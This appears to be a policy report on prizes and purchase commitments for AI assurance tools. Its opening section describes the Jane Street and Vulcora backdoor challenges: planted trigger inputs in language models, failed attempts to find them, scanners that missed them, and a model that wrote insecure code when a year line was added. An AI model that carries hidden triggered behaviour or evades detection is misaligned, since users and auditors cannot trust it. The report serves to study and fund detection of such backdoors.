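### A hidden trigger that almost nobody found

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three language models that otherwise behaved normally. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. Jane Street advertised the contest on the Dwarkesh Podcast and offered $50,000 for the best attempts and write-ups. It said it was not sure anyone could solve the puzzle.

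Each of the three models had 671 billion parameters. Jane Street let entrants prompt them and inspect their internal activity over the internet. Entrants who could afford the computers to run the models could also download the weights. A fourth, much smaller model served as a warm-up.

About 100 people entered. According to tushard's summary of Jane Street's results in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 found the warm-up backdoor and three fully solved the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two large models. In the warm-up, the first 15 digits of pi made the model output the golden ratio. In the first large model, a grid of dots and letter Os made it output the next step of the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation.

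Jane Street offered the money for the best attempts, so it could name winners in May even though two of the three models remained unsolved. If it had promised $50,000 only for solving all three, it would have paid nothing and might have received fewer write-ups of partial progress.

### Convincing answers that were wrong

In March, Kruger (2026) wrongly announced in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* that all three large models were solved. The evidence included thousands of test prompts, an analysis of the weights, comparisons with similar prompts that had no effect, and a behaviour that supposedly confirmed every trigger. Another participant replied that Kruger had completely solved the challenge.

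When Jane Street published its results on 12 May, Kruger added a correction saying the answers were wrong for every model. The supposed confirmation came from a model adopting whatever role the prompt gave it. Kruger's weight analysis had found the dots and letter Os of the real trigger, but Kruger had dismissed them as noise and chosen the word "October" instead.

Other entrants had the same trouble and were less confident. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, describes strings that made the models repeat a word endlessly. Two control experiments suggested that the behaviour was planted, but the proposed answer for the first model had nothing to do with the Game of Life. The organisers had been deliberately vague about what a backdoor would look like, and zxsimon had no principled way to tell a planted behaviour from an ordinary oddity.

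A panel of experts without an answer key might well have given Kruger a prize. This is a strong reason to include an answer key, as the specimen trigger for hidden behaviour does.

The answer key can also be faulty. Jane Street acknowledged that the warm-up trigger was broader than it had intended and often fired when someone merely mentioned pi. In a reply to the organiser ricsonc in *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, one entrant reported testing the official trigger and shorter versions of it about 1,200 times. The golden ratio appeared in only eight answers, while some unrelated-looking prompts produced it reliably. An entrant who answered "any mention of pi" would have described the model better than the official answer did, and would have had good grounds for an appeal if £10 million had depended on the exact digits.

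A model can also have real problems that nobody planted. Tushard found that the first model wrote a login program that stored passwords insecurely when a harmless line such as "Current year: 2025." was added to its instructions, and a safer program without that line. This was not the backdoor, so it didn't count in the puzzle, but a company using the model might have cared about it more than about the Game of Life.

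The result suggests that a tool able to find 377 of 400 planted behaviours may be some way off. The comparison is rough, because Jane Street's models were far larger than those in the specimen test and its triggers were arbitrary strings that no one would type by chance. But its entrants could compare each model with the original version, which the specimen rules forbid. A government would be wise to run a small unpaid trial before choosing the pass mark, and to expect lower scores for behaviour with a secret trigger.

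### A sealed answer and a fixed condition

A smaller contest later in 2026 came closer to paying only when a technical challenge was met. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, from the technology vendor Vulcora, presented seven small language models, one of which contained an undisclosed trigger sentence. The prize was for recovering that exact sentence. Vulcora published a cryptographic commitment to the answer before the launch. Entrants could test a sentence themselves, because the right one would set off the hidden behaviour.

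This leaves little room for argument, because Vulcora could not change the target and no judge had to decide whether an answer was good enough. ArianVR wrote in *Backdoor Challenge Announcement* that every open-source scanner tested had passed all seven models as clean, and that several had ranked a clean model as more suspicious than the one with the backdoor.

The announcement also said that the prize would double every day until Vulcora revealed the answer on 21 July. A rising prize attracts attention, but it can also encourage teams to delay their entries. If only the first correct entry wins, a team that already has the sentence gains on average by waiting a day, unless it thinks a rival has a more than even chance of submitting it first. A government that wanted results quickly should instead let the prize shrink over time.

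Even a condition as clear as this one rewards finding the answer, whether or not the method is useful elsewhere. Someone might find the sentence with a method that works only on one tiny model. To buy a tool that works on other models, the funder would need a larger test, like the one in the specimen trigger.

In an earlier academic contest, held from September 2023 to March 2024, researchers at MIT offered $4,000 for a new method of rediscovering trojans, also called backdoors, in an image-recognition network. The target was to beat the existing record. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four successful entries, one of which set a new record. The existing record is a convenient threshold because the funder doesn't have to guess what is possible, but a method that beats it by a little may not be one an auditor would use.

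### Martian's interpretability prize

Martian, an interpretability company, has offered $1 million for research in its field, with a focus on models that write code. Code suits this research because anyone can run a program and inspect each step, which makes it easier to check explanations of what the model was doing.

The sum is far larger than Jane Street's, but much of it is not pull funding. Martian offers grants for promising directions as well as awards for finished work. It says in its announcement that it will judge papers on how much progress they *could* make on four problems: whether methods generalise to other models, help with practical work, give a complete explanation, and work on the largest models. This requires judges to forecast what a paper could achieve, as a grant committee does.

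A fixed threshold would have been arbitrary without an agreed measure. Martian argues that interpretability lacks good benchmarks, and that researchers often compare a new method only with other weak methods or show that its output looks plausible. It asks for benchmarks in which researchers know the right answer in advance, or in which a method must help with a real task such as finding backdoors, and it wants them to include simple alternatives for comparison.

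If the grants produce benchmarks of that kind, a later funder could use them to set the conditions for paying a prize. The $1 million might then be better value as preparation for that prize than as a prize itself. But Martian sells its expertise in interpretability and has its own research programme, so a government would want people with no stake in a particular method to check any benchmark before committing public money on the basis of it.

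### Other contests of 2026

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, set a contest for programs that estimate how small neural networks with random weights behave by studying those weights, without relying on running the networks on many sample inputs. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes one kind of prize for the best score and another for the organisers' favourite idea, which tries to separate two criteria that judges usually mix. The organisers encourage entrants to use AI models as much as they like.

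Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set the prizes for ideas at $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second, and state that the centre will award them at its discretion. The centre is less interested in code that wins by endless fine-tuning, or that an AI has optimised until nobody can follow it. The guidelines make clear that a score doesn't capture everything the centre values, so entrants cannot complain afterwards of a hidden minimum, as the XPRIZE finalists did. Discretionary awards would be riskier with millions of pounds at stake. The centre also changed its timetable during the contest, which matters little to a hobbyist but could be costly for a firm that had borrowed money.

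Two academic contests set narrower tasks. Entrants in the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* had until 25 October 2026 to submit methods for predicting whether a model's answer to a problem is robust. The organisers then spent two weeks validating the results and checking that teams had followed the rules, before a workshop on 11 December. Entrants in the Anti-BAD Challenge (2025), held for a 2026 conference on machine-learning security, had to find ways to remove backdoors from language models while keeping the models useful.

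### How the contests compare

| Contest | Money offered | Target | Scoring | When organisers pay | Evidence of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–25 | $22.5 million in the two main rounds | Relative: top seven, then top three | Mostly automatic, with patches checked by hand | After each round, plus free computing and $1.4 million for deployment | Code released and reused in research; practical barriers to wider use |
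| UK–US privacy challenges, 2022–23 | $1.6 million | Relative | Selection of papers, then tests by red teams | In stages, beginning with written plans | Prototypes, with no confirmed routine use |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | Up to $250,000 | Quality bar without a fixed number | Measurements and expert judgement | After results | Other researchers reused the tasks |
| Jane Street, 2026 | $50,000 | Relative: best attempts and write-ups | Organisers' judgement, with an answer key | After results | Methods published; no finished tool |
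| Martian, 2025–26 | $1 million | Progress on four problems | Expert judgement | Mixed: grants and awards | Too early to tell |
| Vulcora, 2026 | $51,200 | Absolute: the exact trigger sentence | Automatic | Only on success | Not designed to produce a tool |

None of the five larger or better-known contests in the table paid only for meeting a fixed assurance threshold. The organisers had different reasons. DARPA could measure performance very precisely but did not know in 2023 how good AI systems would be two years later. Jane Street did not know whether its puzzle had a solution, and Martian was paying partly for the measures themselves. In each case, a relative or discretionary prize let the organiser run the contest without guessing what was achievable.

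Contests that measure what AI can do have used fixed thresholds with much larger sums. *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025) describes a $1 million prize for the first open-source AI to score above 90% on a coding test. The organisers began collecting the test questions only after 616 teams had submitted their systems, so nobody could have trained on them. They also offered smaller prizes in each round, which gave teams a reason to enter before they could reach 90%. A government could copy this for assurance tools by paying modest sums to the best entries each year and keeping the £10 million for the first to reach the threshold.

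Someone has to build and verify every test model for a contest on hidden behaviour, whereas programming contests have a steady supply of new problems with answers that a computer can check. That may be why the sums offered for fixed assurance conditions have been so small. Vulcora's $51,200 would cover a few months of one engineer's work, so a government can learn very little from its contest about whether a company would spend £1 million of its own money in the hope of winning £10 million.

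## Results of prizes and purchase commitments in other fields

Older and larger schemes in farming, medicine, fuel and transport give better evidence on whether firms respond to money they may never receive. Few allow a fair comparison with what would have happened without them. The most careful attempt at such a comparison concerns ploughs and reaping machines.

### A century of British farming prizes

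From 1839 the Royal Agricultural Society of England held a yearly show at which inventors competed for cash and medals. The society announced most prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the machines, for instance by harvesting a real field. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) matched records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from 98 shows up to 1939 with British patents.

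Brunt and colleagues sorted the inventions into categories, such as ploughs and dairy equipment, and checked whether a category attracted more entries and patents in years when the society offered more for it. The society might have favoured fields that were already booming, which would make its prizes look more effective than they were. To address this, the researchers also looked separately at 1856–72, when prizes rotated among three groups of machines on a fixed schedule, so the timing of a plough prize didn't depend on whether ploughs were already booming.

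| Change in the prizes on offer | Entries, 1839–1939 | Entries, 1856–72 | Patents, 1856–72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much cash in total | 7% more | 12% more | Less than 1% more |
| One extra medal of any kind | 12% more | No clear effect | 8% more |
| One extra gold medal | 53% more | 144% more | 16% more |

The prizes clearly attracted entries. The evidence that they led to more invention is weaker, because over the whole century they had no detectable effect on patents. Even in the rota years, doubling the cash barely changed the number of patents. Gold medals seem to have had a much larger effect, but the society offered only 16 of them in a hundred years, so a few contests could account for the result. The society also tended to offer extra cash with a gold medal. When Brunt and colleagues allowed for the cash, the effect on patents fell to 12%, and one of their two estimates for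 entries was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The cash prizes never covered the cost of the work. The average prize was about a third of the price of a single winning machine, and in 1848 the makers unanimously complained that even winners lost money. They kept entering because a typical show drew about 100,000 visitors, and a winner could advertise the society's approval to farmers. Doubling the number of cash prizes while keeping their average size the same raised entries by 23%, but making each prize larger did not raise entries.

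A prize for reapers might simply draw inventors away from ploughs. Of the 454 people who entered more than once in the rota years, 95 changed category, but the prizes had no measurable effect on the odds of changing. The 2011 paper concluded that redirected effort could not explain the rise in patents. In the published article, also called *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) accepted that redirected effort explained part of the rise.

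The prizes may also have influenced inventors who never competed for them. Among these inventors, a gold medal was associated with a 36% rise in patents that their owners later paid £50 to renew, a sign that the patents were valuable. There were so few gold medals, however, that other events in those years could also explain the rise. Brunt and colleagues suggest that inventors learned from the prizes which problems were worth solving. A payout from the British government might guide assurance firms in the same way.

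The society spent more on testing than on prizes. By 1878 it was spending about £2,000 a year on trials. Seven years at that rate would exceed all the cash it awarded in the century, about £13,300 in 1871 prices.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment for vaccines against pneumococcus. The World Health Organization estimated that this bacterium killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, launched the scheme in 2009. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes how it worked.

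A company signed a ten-year contract to supply a set number of doses a year at no more than $3.50 each. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million secured 15% of the fund, or $225 million. The fund added $3.50 to the price of each dose until the company had used up its share, after about 64 million doses. The company earned $7 on each of those doses and $3.50 on each later one, or $4.25 on average over 300 million doses.

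Paying the extra money early helped companies recover the cost of building factories. Tying each company's share to the capacity it promised was also important, because if the fund had just added $3.50 to every dose, a sole supplier could have built a small factory and slowly collected the whole $1.5 billion.

The scheme's yearly totals in Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* add up to just over a billion doses between 2010 and 2019, and Precision Vaccinations (2021) reported another 139 million for 2020. Gavi estimated that 184 million children had received the vaccine by the end of 2018. By then, nearly half the children in the 73 eligible countries were getting all their doses. India, the largest of those countries, started only in 2017, in five states.

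Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the commitment, credit the vaccines with saving 700,000 lives. At the initial prices, preventing the loss of one year of healthy life cost $83, which is very cheap. They acknowledge that these figures show only that the vaccines were worth buying. The vaccines might have arrived without the commitment, perhaps later or at a different price.

The paper makes a rough comparison between the pneumococcal vaccine and the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. In Gavi's countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine. If it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. This is the best evidence that the commitment itself helped, but it depends on a single comparison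 vaccine, and the two could have spread at different speeds for other reasons. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of public reviews of the paper, calls for robustness checks on the estimates.

### What the commitment did not do

Gavi (2020) lists speeding up the development of suitable vaccines as the scheme's first aim. Critics are largely right that it did not do this. When donors made their pledges in 2007, vaccines against the strains common in poor countries were already in late-stage trials. The legal agreements came into force in June 2009, and GSK's vaccine qualified ten months later, followed by Pfizer's in August 2010. Gavi reports that the final evaluation, which drew on 71 interviews and compared the vaccine with three others, found no evidence that the commitment had accelerated research on new products in the pipeline.

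The same evaluation found that the scheme helped expand supply by making manufacturers more confident that someone would buy. The scheme also encouraged them to put several doses in one vial, which lowered costs. Even so, there were serious shortages for the first three or four years. According to Gavi, an earlier evaluation had warned that the good results could not be attributed to the commitment alone.

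The price was the most contentious part. MSF Access Campaign (2020) argues that the designers knew too little about the manufacturers' costs, and that a ceiling below $3.50 might still have attracted them. Over the following decade, GSK and Pfizer cut their prices by only about 15%.

Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little would have been a much worse mistake than offering too much. They estimate that each dose saves 0.063 years of healthy life. If Gavi had offered $2 per dose instead of $3.50 and the companies had accepted, it could have spent the $1.50 it saved on other health programmes, gaining 0.003 years at $500 per year of healthy life. If the companies had refused, Gavi would have lost the 0.063 years but could have gained 0.007 by spending the full $3.50 elsewhere, a net loss of 0.056. The lower price is therefore the worse choice if the risk of refusal is above 5.4%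 (0.003 ÷ 0.056). If other programmes can save a year for $150, that threshold rises to 25%.

This is a good argument for setting a generous price, but it doesn't show that $3.50 was necessary. Kremer and colleagues themselves think at least one company would probably have accepted less. The argument also works only because the benefit of a dose is large and well measured. Nobody has a comparable figure for a privacy-preserving model check, so DSIT could not use the same argument to justify a high price.

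Competition came only at the end of the commitment, when the Serum Institute of India won approval for a third vaccine in December 2019 and agreed to sell it for $2 a dose, 43% below the starting price, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower-income countries* (2020). The commitment may have helped to attract the company, but the vaccine had also received substantial push funding. Usher (2020) reported in *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* that more than $1 billion in subsidies had gone to GSK and Pfizer. Two days after the Serum Institute signed its contract, donors moved all the remaining money to a COVID-19 fund. Other manufacturers, still a year or two from approval, could no longer expect a subsidy.

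### Guaranteed demand for two kinds of ethanol

A promise to buy can expand production of something that nearly works. American fuel policy shows what may happen when a product still needs a scientific advance. A 2007 law, cited by Clancy and colleagues, required fuel suppliers to blend rising amounts of biofuel into petrol and diesel. This guaranteed demand for both corn ethanol and cellulosic ethanol, which is made from the fibrous parts of plants.

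Corn ethanol met its targets through 2022. Producers already knew how to make it, so the main task was to build more plants. Cellulosic ethanol needed advances in science and engineering before anyone could make it cheaply in large amounts. The law called for 100 million gallons of cellulosic fuel in 2010 and 16 billion in 2022. The Environmental Protection Agency cut the 2010 figure to 6.5 million gallons and cut later targets too.

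The comparison isn't perfect, because the law required the agency to lower the cellulosic target if production fell short, so investors in cellulosic plants had a weaker guarantee than investors in corn plants. But a firmer guarantee would not have solved the chemical problems, and it might have made fuel suppliers pay penalties for not buying fuel that did not exist.

### Spacecraft, driverless vehicles and a medical test

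Prizes and milestone payments have produced equally mixed results.

| Scheme | Money offered | What earned payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's cargo spacecraft programme, from 2006 | About $485 million in the first two agreements | Agreed steps towards a spacecraft that could supply the space station | One of the first two companies dropped out; SpaceX reached the station in 2012 |
| Google Lunar XPRIZE, 2007–18 | $30 million | Landing a privately funded craft on the Moon, moving 500 metres and sending back video | No team launched in time, and nobody won the main prize |
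| DARPA Grand Challenge, 2004 | $1 million | The fastest driverless vehicle to finish a 142-mile desert course | The best vehicle travelled just over 7 miles |
| DARPA Grand Challenge, 2005 | $2 million | The same, over 132 miles | Five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's team won |
| Longitude Prize, 2014–24 | £8 million for the winner | A quick, cheap test to help doctors use antibiotics well | A Swedish company, Sysmex Astrego, won with a test for urinary infections |

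NASA turned to milestone payments after legal and procurement problems forced it to withdraw an earlier contract with Kistler Aerospace, as Clancy and colleagues recount. It held an open competition and paid the winners a fixed sum for each milestone they met. Kistler's successor, Rocketplane Kistler, was one of the first two winners but could not raise enough private money. NASA ended that agreement in 2007, having paid about $32 million of a possible $207 million, and brought in Orbital Sciences.

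SpaceX was close to running out of money in 2008, so it probably could not have waited until 2012 for a single payment. But the milestone payments were not the only reason SpaceX and Orbital later reached the station. SpaceX also knew that NASA needed someone to carry cargo, and in December 2008, well before either company had reached the station, NASA signed supply contracts worth about $3.5 billion with the two companies.

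The Lunar XPRIZE teams had no such customer. Their prize was also much smaller than the cost of a Moon mission, and extending the deadline several times did not make up the difference. In 2018, the year the prize expired, NASA began paying companies to deliver equipment to the Moon. Intuitive Machines made the first soft landing by a private company in February 2024 under one of those contracts. This suggests that a customer was more useful than a prize, although the technology had also improved in the meantime, so a customer may not have been all the teams lacked.

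DARPA's first contest looked like a failure too, but DARPA kept the money, doubled the prize and tried again 19 months later. The first attempt had shown teams what went wrong in a real desert. Many entrants were sponsored university groups that did not need to earn a return for investors. The Royal Agricultural Society had handled a failed contest similarly. According to Brunt and colleagues, its judges withheld a gold medal in 1877 because no sheaf-binding machine was good enough, then awarded it the next year to an improved one. A funder that expects to run a contest twice can set a demanding target.

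A car that could cross an empty desert was still far from being a commercial product. Waymo, which grew out of a Google project that hired people from the DARPA contests, did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020.

The Longitude Prize took about twice as long as planned; its original deadline was 2019. The winning company was founded after the prize began and was part of Sysmex, a large Japanese diagnostics group, by the time it won. Its device can detect a bacterial infection in a urine sample in 15 minutes and identify an effective antibiotic within 45. The result is useful but covers only one kind of infection.

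The original longitude prize, which Parliament created in 1714, went less smoothly. John Harrison had received about half the £20,000 prize by 1765, but a dispute over the conditions held up the last large payment until 1773.

### Do prizes multiply investment?

Supporters of prizes often say that a small purse attracts much larger sums. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways cite NASA's Lunar Lander Challenge as having attracted $20 million of investment with $2 million in prizes. NASA did pay $2 million to two rocket companies, Armadillo Aerospace and Masten Space Systems, in 2008 and 2009. The $20 million can't be checked from the proposal, which has no endnote for the figure and doesn't say who invested the money, when, or in what.

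The $20 million could be what the entrants spent on their rockets or what investors put into the companies afterwards. Money spent on competing is a cost of the contest, even if the government doesn't pay it. Later investment may be a sign that the contest helped companies find backers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten teams each spent $2 million building much the same lander. Together they would have used $20 million worth of engineers' time and materials that could have gone into something else. If NASA could have bought one lander for $5 million, the other $15 million was largely wasted, except for whatever the losing teams learned. The organizers could still truthfully say that the contest attracted ten times its prize money.

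In 2004, XPRIZE awarded a $10 million prize for private suborbital spaceflight. Brunt and colleagues report that 26 teams together spent more than $100 million pursuing it. They cite this as evidence that large prizes often don't cover the cost of the research, and they prefer cheaper rewards such as medals. Others could cite the same figure as a success, because the prize drew more than ten times its value in spending.

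The Google Lunar XPRIZE shows most clearly that the money teams raise does not measure a prize's success. When XPRIZE announced in January 2018 that nobody would win, it said the teams had raised more than $300 million, ten times the prize money. Some of that money paid for skills and companies that lasted, but no team landed a spacecraft on the Moon by the deadline.

High spending shows that entrants expected something valuable, and the prize alone can't explain it. A team that cared only about the prize would spend no more than the purse multiplied by its chance of winning. If entrants together spend ten times the purse, most of them must be hoping for customers, contracts or publicity, overestimating their chances, or enjoying the work. Teams that spent so much only because they overestimated their chances may not enter a second contest.

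At the same ratio, the £50 million British proposal would draw £500 million of private spending. That is about half of what all AI assurance activity contributes to the British economy in a year, so it isn't a sensible forecast. To measure the real effect, DSIT would have to compare the funding of firms that entered with the funding of similar firms that didn't, and subtract what the losers spent on work that nobody could use.

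### What carries over to assurance tools

Purchase commitments have worked best for products that were nearly ready. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) finds a related result in theory, that the best design depends heavily on how far a product has developed. In readiness, a tool that proves what data a developer used to train a large model is closer to cellulosic ethanol than to corn ethanol, and a promise to buy 200 checks would not make its proofs a hundred times faster. Software that proves which model produced an answer already exists, so a purchase commitment could help it spread if it mainly lacks customers.

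Assurance tools also go out of date much faster than vaccines. Gavi could sign ten-year contracts because children would still need protection from the same bacterium ten years later. A tool designed for today's AI models might be useless in two years. A commitment to buy assurance tools would have to be shorter, which gives a company less time to recover its costs, or require the supplier to keep updating the tool, which costs more.

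The vaccine scheme's other major advantage was that its buyer, Gavi, had its own budget. According to Gavi, it spent $448 million on pneumococcal vaccines in 2019, and only $74 million of that, about a sixth, came from the commitment's special fund. If DSIT promised £50,000 towards a check that cost £300,000, someone else would still have to pay the remaining £250,000. AI companies, insurers or regulators might, but none has made a promise like Gavi's.

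Kremer and colleagues point out that requiring users to pay part of the price guards against funding a product that meets the specification but that nobody wants, a greater risk with products that are years away. Their examples for the vaccine scheme use a token contribution from poor countries of around $0.20 a dose, and they argue that even this may have been too high. An AI company could afford much more. If auditors refused to pay even £10,000 for a subsidised check, DSIT would learn before spending the whole fund that it had specified the wrong tool.

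They also warn that companies with a product close to market will lobby for a specification that fits their product and excludes their rivals. This could easily happen with assurance tools, because the AI developers who know most about what is feasible are also potential suppliers.

Measurement is also harder for assurance tools than for vaccines or vehicles, and it can be expensive even for simpler products. The Royal Agricultural Society needed elaborate trials to compare ploughs, and these cost so much that it had to hold fewer contests.

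The success of the society's medals is harder to apply to AI assurance. Buyers of assurance tools have even more trouble judging quality than Victorian farmers did, so an official mark of approval could be worth a lot to a start-up, and it would cost the government little beyond the testing. But a plough maker who won a medal could sell to thousands of farmers, most of whom already bought ploughs. A medal for the best model check would be worth much less if there were only a handful of potential buyers, and it would not help a start-up pay for three years of engineering.

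## Committing public money to a payout that may never fall due

A start-up that spends three years on a model check has to believe that the government will still pay at the end. By then there may be a new minister, a tighter budget or a different department. DSIT was broken up in July 2026, only two years after Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways asked it to provide £50 million. Anyone holding a promise from DSIT that week would have wondered who was going to honour it. The Cabinet Office said that the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST) would now support innovative firms, from basic research onwards. Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that the new government was under pressure to clarify its funding for AI and science.

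### Why teams might not trust the offer

Before anyone enters, the department wants its prize to look generous. Once a team has spent three years building the tool, it can't get that time back, and the department could save money by paying less. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and it is why Clancy and colleagues want precise targets. The problem can arise even under an honest minister, because an official who is short of money may sincerely read a vague condition in the department's favour.

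Suppose, with invented numbers, that a start-up claims a £10 million prize and the department refuses to pay. If the payment trigger is precise, the start-up might have a 90% chance of winning in court. If suing costs £1 million, its claim is worth £8 million. With a vague trigger, its chance might be only 30%, so the claim would be worth £2 million and the department could settle for little more than that. A team that expected such a dispute would value the vague promise of £10 million at about £2 million. If the team had run out of money by then, it might not be able to sue at all.

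Even a department that fully intends to pay must offer a larger prize if teams doubt that it will. In the example with four equal teams, the necessary prize rose from £10.1 million to £12.6 million when teams saw a one-in-five chance that the department would refuse to pay. Removing that doubt would reduce the department's expected payout by about £1.7 million.

### Making refusal difficult

Precise terms help because a court can enforce them. English law has treated public offers of a reward as binding since at least 1893, when the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company had to pay Louisa Carlill the £100 it had advertised to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. The company had also claimed to have put £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity, and the judges took this as evidence that the offer was serious.

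An advertisement alone is still a weak basis for three years of work, because whoever makes such an offer may be able to withdraw it before anyone has finished. The department could sign a contract with each team at registration that states when the department may cancel and what it would then owe.

The promise would be more credible if an outside bank or trust held the £10 million and paid whoever the judges named, because a new minister could not then spend it on something else. Donors to the pneumococcal vaccine commitment used the World Bank in a similar way, and the bank agreed to pay on schedule even if a donor was late.

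The fund holder and the judges both need to be independent. If a minister can replace the judges, the government could avoid paying out even when the money is held in trust. Independent judges also can't secure the payout if the department has already spent the prize money.

### British budget rules

Parliament votes money to departments a year at a time, within limits that the Treasury usually sets for several years in a spending review. A prize fits badly into this system because nobody knows when someone will win. If DBIST budgeted £10 million for 2029–30 and someone won a year later, DBIST might have to give up the unspent money and find another £10 million. The Treasury lets departments carry unspent money forward only within limits.

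Putting the money in a trust at the start would solve this, but it conflicts with another Treasury principle, that departments should not pay out money before they need to. The Treasury could make an exception, and a pull fund would be a good reason for one, but DBIST would have to get the exception before announcing the prize.

The promise would probably also count as a contingent liability, a cost that falls due only if an uncertain event happens. Government guarantees are the usual example. Under the Treasury's approval framework, a department has to explain why it needs to take on the liability, the most it could cost, how likely the department is to have to pay, how it will limit the risk, and whether it can afford the bill. Departments also have to notify Parliament of large liabilities outside their normal business.

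A prize should be easier to approve than many guarantees, because its maximum cost is known and the government gets something useful whenever it pays. The chance of payment is harder to estimate. The 68% in the four-team example comes from assuming that each team has a 25% chance of success, which no official could check in advance.

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways argued that a government could borrow for the scheme because research counts as investment. Treasury budgets treat most research as capital spending, which departments must keep separate from day-to-day costs. A prize for new research might count as capital, but the salaries of the people running the contest might not. An annual fee for using a finished tool would look even more like a day-to-day cost. DBIST should agree with the Treasury how each cost will be classified before it chooses a form of payment. Otherwise, a team could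 win and then wait while officials worked out which budget the money should come from.

### Procurement and subsidy law

Whether procurement law applies to a prize depends largely on what the government gets in return. The Procurement Act 2023 covers contracts to supply goods, services or works to a public body. A prize looks more like a purchase if the winner must license its tool to AISI, and more like a grant if the winner keeps the tool and the public learns only that it works.

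The Act exempts some research contracts that benefit the public, and it sometimes allows a public body to buy a prototype without a competition. Neither provision clearly covers buying 200 finished model checks, so a purchase commitment would probably need its own competition.

A department can also avoid the Act on national security grounds. In July 2026, UKRI (2026), the government's main research funding body, abandoned a planned £275 million tender for supercomputing hardware after deciding that the contract was exempt, citing recent government guidance on national security. An assurance tool that AISI used on the most dangerous models might qualify for the same exemption. That would save time, but firms already being asked to trust the government a great deal would lose the Act's protections.

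A prize, or a £50,000 top-up on each sale, is probably a subsidy, while buying a tool at its market price normally is not. Under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, a subsidy should be proportionate, change what the recipient does, and not normally cover costs that the recipient would have paid anyway. A prize announced before the work begins can meet these requirements more easily than a reward for work already done. DBIST would still have trouble justifying a prize for something that several companies were about to sell, such as an ordinary AI firewall.

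### American prize law

Clancy and colleagues note that many American agencies had no authority to hold prize competitions until the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010. Under that act, an agency can't announce a prize until all the prize money has been provided by Congress or promised in writing by a partner. Money that Congress provides for these prizes remains available until the agency spends it. Britain could copy both rules, which would give investors much of the reassurance that a trust would.

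The act does not do the same for purchase commitments. Congress usually limits the years in which an agency can spend its money. Clancy and colleagues say this limit may force an agency to use an outside fund holder or choose a form of funding that pays sooner.

Senate bill S. 3809 deals with AI prize competitions, but an agency needs both permission and money to run one, and Congress normally provides the two in separate laws.

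### The commitment to buy AI chips

The British government recently made a much larger purchase commitment than the one proposed for assurance. In November 2025 Liz Kendall, then science secretary, promised £100 million for inference chips, which run trained AI models. *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* describes this as a "first customer" promise to buy chips that "meet set performance standards", modelled on the purchase of COVID vaccines. In June, DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised the sum to £150 million and said DSIT would award it that summer, with another £250 million to follow for other specialised chips.

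The award came in December. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026) named three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, as the winners of contracts worth £146.8 million. The government kept its promise, although several months late, despite a change of Prime Minister and the break-up of the department that made it. This is encouraging for anyone who might rely on a British pull fund. The sum is nearly three times what Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways wanted for the whole of AI assurance.

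It is less clear how much of the scheme is pull funding. "Set performance standards" could mean a demanding target, such as a number of answers per second from a named model within a fixed electricity budget, or something much looser. The December announcement covered contracts, not payments for working chips. According to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), the chips are due to go live in a public supercomputer in early 2028. The contracts reward results if the companies earn most of the money by delivering hardware that passes a test, but they are closer to Sovereign AI's R&D procurement if the companies receive most of it while still developing the chips.

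The commitment also differs from the vaccine scheme in who can benefit. Gavi kept money available for later suppliers, and the Serum Institute of India qualified ten years after the launch. The chip contracts use up 98% of the £150 million, so a fourth company with a better chip in 2027 would have to compete for the later £250 million.

The government's Sovereign AI fund also invested in two of the winners, joining a funding round for OLIX announced in August and investing in Fractile in November. Teams usually worry that a funder will refuse to pay for a good product, but these investments create a risk that the government might pay for one that falls short. If Fractile's chip narrowly failed its test, refusing payment would reduce the value of the government's own shares. An assurance fund should keep the people who manage its investments out of payment decisions, or not invest in entrants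 at all.

The government can use the chips it buys, because it needs computing power for researchers and public bodies. AISI could use some assurance tools itself, but a promise to pay for 200 model checks would also depend on auditors and AI companies wanting them.

### The Climate Innovation Pull Facility

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) has spent several years preparing what it calls a "pull facility", a fund that would use foreign aid money to help developing countries adopt clean technology. DESNZ's *Climate Innovation Pull Facility* (2023) put its planned size at up to £185 million, subject to approval. An outside manager would run the fund and choose a few large projects, each worth £10–50 million.

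| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 | Early discussions with possible suppliers |
| December 2023 | First notice, with the formal contract notice expected in July 2024 |
| July 2024 | Another notice, inviting suppliers to comment on the plans that September |
| February 2025 | Tender for a manager opens, with bids due in April |
| October 2025 | DESNZ announces a new deadline of 20 November 2025 |
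| June 2026 | Planned start of the manager's contract |

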